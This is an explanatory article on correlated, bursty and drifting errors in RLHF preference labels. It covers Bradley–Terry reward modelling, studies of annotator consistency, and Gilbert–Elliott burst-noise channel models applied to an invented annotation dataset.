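# Correlated and Time-Varying Error in Human Feedback

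## How preference labels are turned into a reward, and what independence assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Annotators, usually paid contractors, read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, called the reward model, to many of these choices. The reward model gives any response a numerical score, and developers then train the language model to write responses that score well.

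The usual way of fitting a reward model assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent of one another. Correlated and time-varying errors violate this assumption. A tired annotator can get a dozen comparisons wrong in an hour, and a whole team can slowly change its idea of a good answer or believe the same plausible falsehood. Independent mistakes mostly average out as a dataset grows, but mistakes with a common cause can remain, and the language model can then learn them.

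### From two responses to a score

Lambert gives a typical comparison in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains Rayleigh scattering, and the other vaguely mentions "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator picks the first, and that choice is recorded as a preference label. The label carries little information. Lambert notes in the course textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the chosen response only has to be better than the other, and both can be wrong. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers usually reduce this rating to a win or loss before training.

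To get from wins and losses to scores, developers borrow a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Agresti (1992) illustrates this kind of data with wine-tasters who compare brands of chardonnay two at a time. Every wine has a hidden score, and the log-odds that a taster prefers one wine to another equal the difference between their scores. With r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x, the Bradley–Terry model reads

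P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A score difference of 0 gives an even chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only differences have meaning.

A response from a language model may appear in only one comparison, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response. The reward model is therefore a neural network that computes the score from the text. It is often a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. What it learns from one comparison, including the annotator's mistakes, carries over to responses that no annotator has seen.

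The last step trains the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the goal as maximising

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

over prompts x and over the responses y that the policy π writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π₀, typically the model as it stood before this step, and τ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the policy can drift into text that the reward model happens to overrate. The best policy under this objective takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by exp(r/τ) and rescales. With τ at 0.1, a score advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of one response against another by about 148, which is why *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*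 (2026) warns that errors which look minor in the reward can grow in the policy.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the labels themselves. Liu and colleagues show that this method maximises the same Bradley–Terry likelihood, with the reward rewritten in terms of the policy. It therefore makes the same assumptions about the labels.

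### Where independence enters

Suppose there are n labels, and label i records that an annotator chose response cᵢ over response dᵢ for prompt xᵢ. Developers look for the scoring function r that maximises the log-likelihood

log L(r) = Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, cᵢ) − r(xᵢ, dᵢ) ), with i running from 1 to n.

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. The term is near zero if the model confidently predicted that choice, and a large negative number if it confidently predicted otherwise.

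The sum above assumes that, once the prompts and responses are known, no label helps to predict any other. In general, the probability of a whole dataset is the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. The logarithm turns this product into the sum above only if each label's probability doesn't depend on the labels before it. Under this assumption, knowing that an annotator got the last six comparisons wrong would not help to predict the seventh.

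A second assumption is that every term can use the same r, with no index for who gave the label or in which week. Liu and colleagues point out that this amounts to giving all annotators one preference mechanism. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call the idealised quantity behind it a "stable target preference probability", meaning that one response has some fixed chance of beating another and disagreement is noise around that figure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence, which it describes as "no annotator effects", among the Bradley–Terry assumptions and adds that practice often violates them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the typical annotator's own choices on similar prompts are less steady than a fixed probability suggests.

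The theoretical model in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) makes the labels independent by drawing an annotator at random for every query and sampling that person's preference once. The labels stay independent however much annotators differ, because no one's habits link one label to the next. In real collection, one person labels many queries. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the method to deep learning, reports experiments in which each contractor compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of short video clips, taking three to five seconds per pair on average.

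Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which makes the choice probability 0.9 · σ(difference) + 0.05. The wrong response therefore always has at least a 5% chance of being chosen, however large the difference. This is a sensible correction for slips, but the 10% is the same for every label, so a careless answer is no more likely after another careless answer than after a careful one.

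Dependence between comparisons caused practitioners trouble early on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes annotators who ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at once. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, which are not independent, since anyone who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping the comparisons from each prompt together in one training step prevented this, but it did not address dependence between different rankings, whether by the same person or by different annotators.

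### An invented dataset

The example from here on is an invented dataset. Forty annotators make 20,000 comparisons, 500 each. Twenty of them work for one vendor and twenty for another. The labels arrive in ten weekly batches of 2,000, so each annotator contributes 50 a week. Weekly delivery is realistic. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of such batches, with more of the early ones discarded.

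Five of each annotator's 50 weekly comparisons are anchor items, which the research team includes to measure the annotators. All annotators get the same five. Three are new each week, with right answers the team has settled in advance. The other two are the same every week. Each of the remaining 18,000 comparisons gets one label from one annotator. This has precedent. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), major public preference datasets either use a single annotator per example or publish only a consensus.

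### Bursts, drift and shared error

A flip is a label that reverses what the intended standard would give. A burst is a run of labels, from one annotator or one batch, in which flips are much more frequent than usual. Suppose one of the forty annotators normally flips 5% of labels but, during an hour when they are tired, flips ten out of 25. Their flip rate over all 500 labels is then about 7%, which looks like mild carelessness. But if flips were independent at a 7% rate, the chance of ten or more in a given stretch of 25 labels would be about three in a million. Finding the burst therefore requires looking at the order of the labels, not just the overall rate.

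Drift is a gradual or stepwise change in how annotators judge the same material. For example, 60% of annotators might prefer the longer of two sound answers in week one, but only 40% by week ten, after reviewers repeatedly praise brevity. A reward model that ignores time would fit a value near 50%, or no preference, which is accurate only for the middle weeks. Drift is also easy to confuse with a change in the material being judged. Developers like to collect comparisons on responses from a recent version of the model in training, as Lambert explains, so week ten may contain different writing from week one. The two repeated anchor items help distinguish these causes because their text stays the same, so a change in the choices on them reflects a change in the annotators.

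Shared error is error that several annotators make on the same items for a common reason. Suppose one anchor item is a historical question. The first response gives the wrong date fluently and confidently, the second gives the right date with some hesitation, and all forty annotators choose the first. Each of them may be careful and work alone. A forty-first annotator would probably make the same choice, and an agreement check would show perfect agreement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that its training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A figure like that measures consistency, so it goes up even when two annotators make the same mistake. Agreement can't be measured at all on the 18,000 comparisons that have only one label.

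Real cases can mix these types. If a vendor changes how it trains its twenty annotators in week six, they may all drift in the same direction, so their errors are shared and also change over time.

Whether more labels help depends on whether the error adds variance or bias. Suppose a hundred people label one comparison and 70 of them choose A. The fitted score difference is log(70/30), or 0.85, with a standard error of 0.22. If the hundred labels were really ten opinions, each recorded ten times, the fitted difference would still be 0.85 but its standard error would be 0.69. The effective number of labels, meaning how many independent labels would give the same precision, would be ten. This error adds variance, because the estimate scatters around the right value more widely than the likelihood implies, and more independent opinions would reduce the scatter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give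 a larger example, in which 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group. The effective number is then 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48.

Collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove bias. In another illustration from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a fifth of the labels come from annotators whose condition, such as strain from distressing material, shifts their chance of choosing A by 15 percentage points. On a pair that deserves an even split, the expected share for A becomes 53%. With 100 independent labels, the standard error is 5 points, too large for the 3-point shift to be noticeable. With 10,000, it is half a point, and the estimate settles near 53% and looks reliable. This can happen even when the labels are perfectly independent, because the assumption that fails is that the probability of choosing A is fixed. Correlation would only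 make the estimate of the shift less precise. Both illustrations use made-up values, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the mechanism as a hypothesis. They say that no one has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

So the cause of an error matters less here than its direction. An hour of random clicking mostly reduces precision, although even scattered label flips pull the fitted scores closer together. If an annotator instead always picks the longer response, the result is directional error, which favours one kind of response. After enough hours of this, the reward model scores responses higher for being longer.

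### Errors, disagreements and changes of mind

A label can be called flipped only relative to a standard, which has to be stated. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of standard matters. It reanalyses 500 items on which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another. Two months later, the same annotators had reviewed the pooled labels and explanations blind. With the consensus as the standard, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on the rest. With each annotator's own later verdict as the standard, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items than on the rest, and nearly all the variation was between annotators rather than between items. The study had only four annotators, the task was not preference labelling, and the researchers identified ambiguity from the labels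 themselves, which inflates the first figure. Even so, changing the standard reversed which items appeared more prone to error.

Much disagreement in preference data is probably legitimate. One person wants a six-line recipe and another wants encouragement along the way, and neither is mistaken. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which more than 30% of examples showed disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases looked like pure annotation error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines as noise, which better methods can reduce, and disagreement caused by differences of belief and experience as signal, which researchers should keep. It is often impossible to tell the two apart from the labels alone. A 70:30 split might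 come from one population that mildly prefers A or from two groups with strong, opposite preferences, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise preferences alone do not identify the mix of annotator types.

People's preferences also drift during labelling and after it, as Lambert observes in *Lecture 8*. If users have come to like shorter answers by week ten, annotators who now favour them are up to date and the labels from week one are stale. Developers change the standard too. The InstructGPT researchers had annotators prioritise helpfulness in training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A label favouring a full answer to a dangerous request can be correct under the first standard and a flip under the second.

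In the invented dataset, a label is a flip if it contradicts the written instruction that both vendors received in week one, as the research team would apply it. No label is a flip when the instruction allows either choice. If the instruction requires the more complete answer, a week-ten label for the shorter one is a flip even if it matches what users now want. In that case, the remedy may be to rewrite the instruction.

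## What has been measured about bursts, drift and inconsistency

Researchers have seldom applied a written standard to every item in real preference data, so they look for indirect signs of error instead of counting flipped labels. These signs may include a person reversing an earlier choice, a team's agreement falling over the weeks, or a label depending on the item before it. Much of the evidence comes from tasks other than choosing between two responses, such as judging the sentiment of tweets, and applies to preference labels only by analogy.

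### The same person, asked twice

The most direct test shows people the same comparison again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), paid volunteers compared two answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT. A language model had written one answer with access to their personal details and the other without. Ten of the volunteers returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 51 times, or 68%. They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called that answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". One would expect stronger preferences to repeat more often, as they did here, but with so few repeats the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. A second verdict of "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat, so some of the 24 failures may not have been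 reversals.

The Bradley–Terry model can produce a 68% retest agreement rate without any bursts or drift. If someone chooses A with probability 0.8 every time, two independent choices match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. So a single retest figure cannot distinguish independent noise from correlated error. Researchers would need to know whether the reversals cluster in certain people, hours or weeks, and 75 repeats from ten people are too few to show that. Repeats also miss any error that a person makes both times, such as those of an annotator who always picks the longer answer.

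In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three people scored 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them scored 250 of the texts again. Each person's new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones, at 0.58 and 0.42, while the two sets of new scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.68.

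The choice of texts could explain this apparent drift towards a common standard. The researchers had picked 220 of the 250 texts because one person's score lay more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Texts picked this way contain a disproportionate number of first-round mistakes, so a second round would bring the scores closer together even if nobody's standard had changed. Among the texts on which everyone had agreed at first, most scores moved by no more than 25 points.

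Gailit and colleagues also had GPT-5 score all 1,000 texts three times. The three runs correlated at 0.98, far higher than any correlation the people achieved. But GPT-5 consistently scored news stories full of quotations as much more subjective than the people did, probably because it counted the quoted opinions as part of the article's view.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, built hidden repeats into a long labelling job. Two of the researchers read 1,000 sentences containing "rather than" from papers on language processing, in two batches on different days, and marked the uses that annoyed them. In each batch, 40 sentences from early on came back later under new identifiers. The first annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats, and the second to 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from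 "annoying" to another label, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none from it. There was little sign of a trend.

Both showings of a sentence fell within the same batch, however, so the repeats could not detect a change between batches. The second annotator found 5.6% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend within either batch. Both batches sampled those papers at random and in the same proportions, so a change in the material is an unlikely cause. The increase is about twice its standard error, which makes it suggestive at best. If the increase is real, the drift was a step between sessions, and only items repeated across batches would detect it, like the two anchor items that return every week in the invented dataset.

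The first annotator reported growing more irritated by the phrase over time, but their rate for 2026 papers was nearly the same in both batches (11.5% and 11.6%). It rose to 17.9% in another set labelled later. People may therefore be poor judges of when they have drifted.

People repeat some judgements more consistently than others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people's ratings of the similarity between two responses were highly stable when they repeated them after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Changes in taste probably affect similarity ratings less than they affect preferences.

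### Similar prompts, unequal scores

Exact repeats are rare in existing datasets, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched for near-repeats. They used two datasets in which each person scored many items on a scale up to 100. In PRISM, people scored language model responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were.

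The researchers represented each prompt's meaning as a vector and measured the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 for identical prompts. They paired two prompts scored by the same person if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

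It is doubtful that such pairs deserve equal scores, especially in PRISM. Pairs are matched only by prompt, so a pair can contain two different responses, and an annotator who gives 85 to a good one and 40 to a poor one has done the job properly. The researchers began with 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683. When they also required identical responses, 65 remained, and requiring the same language model as well left 44.

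The median of 56.4% appears to come from a much larger pool, with 43,933 pairs at the same threshold. In that pool, the rate of inconsistency hardly depends on how similar the prompts are: it is 54.0% at a similarity threshold of 0.6 and 54.8% for identical prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but the rate would also stay nearly constant if it mostly measured how widely a person's scores spread over different responses.

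The 44 exact repeats, which are harder to explain away, differ in score by 35 points on average. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. But the researchers examined only repeats with a gap of at least 15 points, so these cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often.

The PluriHarms result is based on seven pairs of prompts, each scored by 90 to 100 people. One researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent and decided which prompt was more harmful in the other four. The published counts imply that in about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies, the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt the researcher considered more harmful. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the score differences were above 15 points and 17% were above 30. The 29% is a better estimate of real inconsistency.

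Results differed even among the three equivalent pairs. Two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives produced gaps above 30 points in only 5% of cases. Two questions about reverse-engineering an app did so in 22%, but their average scores were almost the same, at 48 and 49, so the gaps must have run in both directions. Two requests for help overriding a reactor's safety systems produced such gaps in 24% of cases, and their average scores differed too, at 80 and 65. The milder wording may have misled many people at once, which would be a shared error. Or the other wording, which mentions "ignoring alarms", may describe something worse, in which case the pair was not equivalent.

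Scores may also be less steady than preference labels. Someone who scores everything 20 points lower on Tuesday than on Monday will look inconsistent, but will still rank two responses the same way if they judge both on the same day.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators moves the mean harm rating by over 13 points and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. For this result they measured inconsistency differently, comparing the variance of each person's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the variance of random sets of that person's scores. A high ratio of the first to the second means that the person's scores vary about as much within a theme as across all themes.

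Both headline figures seem to overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the difference between annotators with ratios below the median and those above it. Dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall mean by only half as much, or about 6.6 points. For the majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators from each group. The verdict differed from the full group's on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts when they drew only from the low-ratio half, and on 11 when they drew only from the high-ratio half. Filtering out the inconsistent half therefore changes about 11% of verdicts, and the 18.6% appears to be the two counts added together.

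The direction of the effect matters more than its exact size. Annotators with high ratios gave lower harm scores (correlation −0.65), which Ghafouri and colleagues read as a bias of inconsistent annotators towards permissiveness. If those scores are errors, they are directional. But they may not be errors, because an annotator who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme will also have a high ratio. Without an outside standard for harm, the result shows that filtering for steadiness changes the verdicts, but not that it improves them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would lead to a better reward model.

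### Longer runs and falling agreement

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, released timestamped labels for 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Three students, all native speakers, classified every tweet by sentiment. After a training batch of 65 tweets, they labelled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May.

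Agreement fell steeply, from a kappa of 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The version of kappa used is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Over the same weeks, runs of identical labels grew longer, averaging 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch and 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh. The increase was clearest in two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as autopilot, in which a tired annotator repeats a label without thinking.

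Chance alone produces runs too. About 15% of the tweets in the final dataset are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If labels with these shares were independent, the average run would be

1 / (1 − (0.15² + 0.42² + 0.43²)) ≈ 1.6.

The late figure of 1.7 to 1.9 is only a little higher, and a change in the tweets could account for it. A batch with 5% positive, 35% negative and 60% neutral tweets would have an average run of 1.9 even if no student labelled on autopilot. The researchers also count runs of five or more as a conservative sign of inattention, but independent labels would produce about eight of these in every 500 tweets. A fairer test would shuffle each student's labels within a batch and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones. Longer real runs would still show only that neighbouring labels depend on each other. Showing a burst of flips would also require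 knowing which labels were wrong.

The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label on a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first and last labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a context and interpret borderline cases similarly, and that coursework deadlines later spread the students' sessions apart and reduced their engagement. Drift would also lower agreement, because if each student's boundary between negative and neutral moved over the weeks, two students who labelled a tweet at different times would apply different boundaries to it.

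The students may also have conferred. The software hid their labels from one another, but three people who label the same tweet in the same minute may be sitting together and talking. Near-perfect agreement on 901 tweets is surprising in a task where the boundary between negative and neutral alone produced 1,448 disagreements between pairs of students. If the students did confer, the early agreement was partly shared judgement, and some of the later fall in agreement came from students starting to work independently. Repeating a few tweets in every batch could have helped to separate this effect from drift.

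Speed was a poor indicator of quality. The students' median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, with most of the drop coming between the first two full batches, while agreement held steady. They also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they didn't. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) describes a similar drop in labelling time over roughly the first 25 tweets of a session. Practice is a likely reason for both drops, so an auditor who flags every fast stretch as a burst would flag many people who have simply learned the task.

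The Setswana study involved only three students, all from one university, but Abdulmumin and colleagues mention an earlier sentiment project in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá in which agreement also declined from batch to batch. That project's researchers did not investigate the cause.

### The influence of the previous item

Neighbouring labels can depend on each other even when the annotator is alert. One annotator of the Estonian texts told Gailit and colleagues that, after several very subjective texts in a row, they had probably begun to look for signs of objectivity and scored the next text lower than they otherwise would have. This is one person's recollection, but Gailit and colleagues also cite experiments that found order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech.

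Pairwise comparisons partly protect against the influence of earlier items, because a general shift towards strictness affects both responses equally and cancels out. A shift in what the annotator pays attention to would still affect the choice. For example, someone who has just read five bloated answers may penalise length in the next comparison more than they would have an hour earlier.

Whether such effects become a shared error depends on how the team arranges the work. In the Estonian project, each person saw the texts in a different random order, so earlier texts added scatter without shifting everyone's answers on a given text in the same direction. If all annotators receive the same queue, the shift is shared. A screen design that all annotators use can also create a shared error. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five versions of a task on hate speech and offensive language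 in tweets, one of which showed every option at once with the hate speech button first. The researchers suspected that the button's position influenced the answers, but they could not isolate the effect because no version reversed the order. They also suspected fatigue but did not test for it.

### How often annotators agree

Published agreement rates for preference labels tend to be near 70%. InstructGPT's annotators, for example, agreed 72.6% of the time. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), a group of trained in-house annotators and a group hired from the general public each judged 209 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called it a tie and the other did not.

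*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found much the same among individuals who judged 120 pairs. In 63% of the cases where two people differed, one had called a tie and the other had preferred one response. When both preferred one, they agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.68. So much of the disagreement is about whether either response is better. Without a tie option, people must choose on these pairs anyway, and their labels may be close to random.

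That study started with six annotators and excluded the one who agreed least with the others. Excluding that person makes sense if they were careless, but it automatically raises the agreement rate. If the other five had shared a mistake, it would also have removed the person who avoided it.

The 68% retest rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is no higher than these agreement rates between different people. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the result is a reason not to assume that disagreement between annotators reflects a difference in taste. If people match their own choice from three days earlier only about two-thirds of the time, they would often disagree with someone who shared their taste exactly.

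### What public datasets leave out

None of these studies followed commercial preference annotators through weeks of ordinary work. Ghafouri and colleagues say they chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items or the timing information such a study needs. The Setswana record has a timestamp for every label, but the labels record sentiment rather than preferences. Lambert's account of weekly deliveries doesn't include the labels. Laboratories and their vendors may hold much better records, since anyone who pays annotators has reason to log who did what and when.

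Without annotators' names and timestamps, nobody could tell the tired annotator's ten flips in the invented dataset from ordinary mistakes. Testing whether an annotator's condition shifts their choices is just as hard without those records.

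## Channel models: from independent flips to bursts

Telephone engineers studied clustered errors long before anyone collected preference labels. They also had better records, because they knew every digit of the test data they sent down a line and could mark where each error occurred. They described the pattern of errors with a channel, a probabilistic rule that turns the digits sent into the digits received. For preference data, the channel turns the true label, which is the choice the written instruction calls for, into the recorded label. An error, or flip, is a recorded label that differs from the true one.

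### Independent flips

The binary symmetric channel, the simplest case, flips each label with the same probability e, regardless of the true answer or any earlier flips. Christiano and colleagues allowed for 10% of answers being random, which amounts to this channel with e = 0.05 because a random answer is right half the time.

Information theory measures in bits how much of the truth survives. Suppose that each response is equally likely to be the right choice before anyone sees the label. A flawless label then supplies one bit, and a label from this channel supplies

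1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry per digit. For the binary symmetric channel, which flips each digit independently with probability e, the capacity is 1 − H(e), where H is the binary entropy function. An annotator who flips 14% of labels therefore supplies at most 0.42 bits per label. Capacity falls to zero at a 50% flip rate, where the labels are random, and rises again beyond it, because an annotator who is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time if the research team knows to reverse the labels.

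### A good state and a bad state

Radio static and switching equipment produce errors in bursts, which independent flips can't reproduce. Gilbert (1960), in *Capacity of a Burst-Noise Channel*, therefore gave the channel two states. Every digit arrives intact in the good state, and errors occur at random in the bad state, because real bursts contain some correct digits. E. O. Elliott, in *Estimates of Error Rates for Codes on Burst-Noise Channels* (1963), set out to estimate error rates for a wider range of channels. What is now called the Gilbert–Elliott model also allows errors in the good state.

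The Gilbert–Elliott channel has four parameters. After each label, an annotator in the good state slips into the bad one with probability p, and an annotator in the bad state recovers with probability r. (This r has nothing to do with the score r(x, A).) The error rate is g in the good state and b in the bad one. Suppose that one annotator in the invented dataset has

p = 0.01, r = 0.09, g = 0.10 and b = 0.50.

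These values are made up.

Over a long period, moves into the bad state must balance moves out of it. If β is the share of time in the bad state, then (1 − β)p = βr, which gives

β = p / (p + r) = 0.01 / 0.10 = 10%.

A bad spell lasts 1/r labels on average, or about 11, and a good spell lasts 1/p, or 100. The overall error rate is

ē = (1 − β)g + βb = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 14%.

By its average alone, this annotator looks the same as one who flips 14% of labels independently.

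The difference lies in how long a state persists. If the annotator is in the bad state now, the chance of being there at the next label is 1 − r, or 91%. If they are in the good state now, it is p, or 1%. The gap between these chances is

m = 1 − p − r = 0.90,

and each further label multiplies it by another 0.9, so that after 20 labels it has shrunk to 12 percentage points. Chatzigeorgiou and Savostyanov (2022), in *Guessing Random Additive Noise Decoding of Network Coded Data*, call this quantity the channel's memory. They note that it can also be negative, in which case the channel tends to alternate. An annotator might behave like that if every lapse made them extra careful on the next comparison.

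The model also fixes the distribution of spell lengths, which is its least plausible feature when applied to people. The chance of recovery is the same after two bad labels as after fifty, so the most common bad spell is one label long. Gilbert admits that only mathematical simplicity justifies this choice. A tired annotator more likely stays tired until they take a break.

### How much 500 labels reveal about the error rate

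Flips are less strongly correlated than the states behind them, since the good state contains some flips and the bad state contains many correct labels. For two labels k places apart, the covariance of their errors is

β(1 − β)(b − g)² mᵏ = 0.09 × 0.16 × 0.9ᵏ = 0.0144 × 0.9ᵏ.

The variance of a single error is ē(1 − ē) = 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.1204, so the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.01296 / 0.1204, or about 0.11. The chance of a flip is 23% right after another flip and 12% right after a correct label.

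A correlation of 0.11 looks harmless, but similar ones at longer distances add to it. The variance of the average error over n labels is roughly

ē(1 − ē)/n × (1 + 2 × the sum of the correlations at all distances).

The powers of 0.9, from the first onwards, add up to 9. LNTwww's *Burst Error Channels*, a page of an online communications tutorial, calls this sum the correlation duration and gives it as 1/(p + r) − 1. The bracket then equals

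1 + 2 × (0.0144 / 0.1204) × 9 ≈ 3.15.

So for estimating the annotator's error rate, the 500 labels are equivalent to about 159 independent ones (500/3.15). The standard error is 2.8 percentage points instead of 1.6.

The figure of 159 applies to the annotator's error rate, not to what a reward model learns from the labels. The flips in a bad spell fall on different comparisons and can push the fitted scores in different directions, so part of their effect cancels. The loss of precision matters most when a team decides which annotators to keep. Suppose the team checks 500 labels from each annotator and dismisses anyone with more than 16% wrong. Someone with a true error rate of 14% would fail just under 10% of the time if flips were independent, and roughly 20% of the time with these bursts. In *Statistical Properties of Gilbert's Burst Noise Model*, Chao (1973) found more generally that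 the usual binomial test rejects more channels with low error rates when errors come in bursts.

The inflation also depends on how many labels are counted together. Counts of flips per ten labels vary 1.75 times as much as they would under independence, and counts per fifty labels vary 2.7 times as much. In *The Gilbert-Elliott Model for Packet Loss in Real Time Services*, Haßlinger and Hohlfeld used this kind of relationship to fit the model to internet packet losses. They derived how much losses should vary over any time scale, matched that to recorded traffic, and found that simple Markov models captured the pattern.

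### Fitting the channel to a record of errors

Wireless links with similar average failure rates can differ greatly in how their failures cluster. Nielsen, Leyva-Mayorga and Popovski (2019), in *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity*, sent a small packet every 100 milliseconds over a mobile network and over Wi-Fi, and counted a packet as failed if it took longer than about 38 milliseconds. Roughly 95% of packets arrived in time on both. But failures on the mobile network came in runs of almost four on average, with a memory of 0.72, while the Wi-Fi link had practically no memory.

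Nielsen and colleagues could estimate p and r by counting transitions because they assumed that every packet fails in the bad state and none fails in the good one. They took p to be the share of successes followed by a failure, and r, the recovery probability, to be the share of failures followed by a success. This method would be badly wrong for the invented annotator, who gets half the labels right even in the bad state. It would put r at 77% and the average bad spell at 1.3 labels instead of 11.

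Without the shortcut, the model needs a lot of data. Gilbert generated 500 digits of noise from known parameters and tried to recover those parameters from the 38 errors in the sample. His formulas gave a negative probability. One of the statistics they used came from only ten cases and was 0.30 when it should have been 0.49. When he fixed the error rate in the bad state at its true value of 50%, he got reasonable estimates of 0.036 for the chance of entering the bad state (true value 0.03) and 0.21 for the chance of leaving it (true value 0.25).

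An annotator in the invented dataset also has 500 labels, but the research team knows the right answer for only 30 of them, the three settled anchor items each week. At a 14% error rate, about four of these would be flips, which is too few to fit four parameters.

Pooling the annotators would supply more flips, but it would also mix people with different error rates. Gilbert fitted two of the noisiest telephone circuits from a large measurement programme. A long-distance circuit needed the two-state model, with bad spells of about 29 digits and a 16% error rate inside them, while a local one was close to a binary symmetric channel. He points out that statistics combined from hundreds of circuits don't follow the two-state model at all, because the circuits differ so much. Similarly, the combined record of forty annotators with different error rates would show clusters of flips even if each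 person's rate were constant.

### Inferring the state from anchor items

Even with the right parameters, one can't observe the state directly, only calculate the probability that it is bad. Gilbert's artificial noise was in the bad state for parts of some long error-free runs, which no one could have detected from the digits alone. Statisticians call a model with unobserved states and visible results a hidden Markov model, and the standard way to track its state is the forward algorithm.

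The algorithm goes through the labels in order and keeps one number, q, the probability that the annotator is in the bad state given the anchor items so far. Over k labels without an anchor item, q drifts back towards its long-run value:

new q = β + mᵏ(q − β).

At an anchor item, Bayes' rule updates it. After a wrong answer,

new q = bq / ( bq + g(1 − q) ),

and after a right answer the same formula applies with 1 − b and 1 − g in place of b and g. For the invented annotator, a wrong answer multiplies the odds of the bad state by five, and a right answer multiplies them by 0.56.

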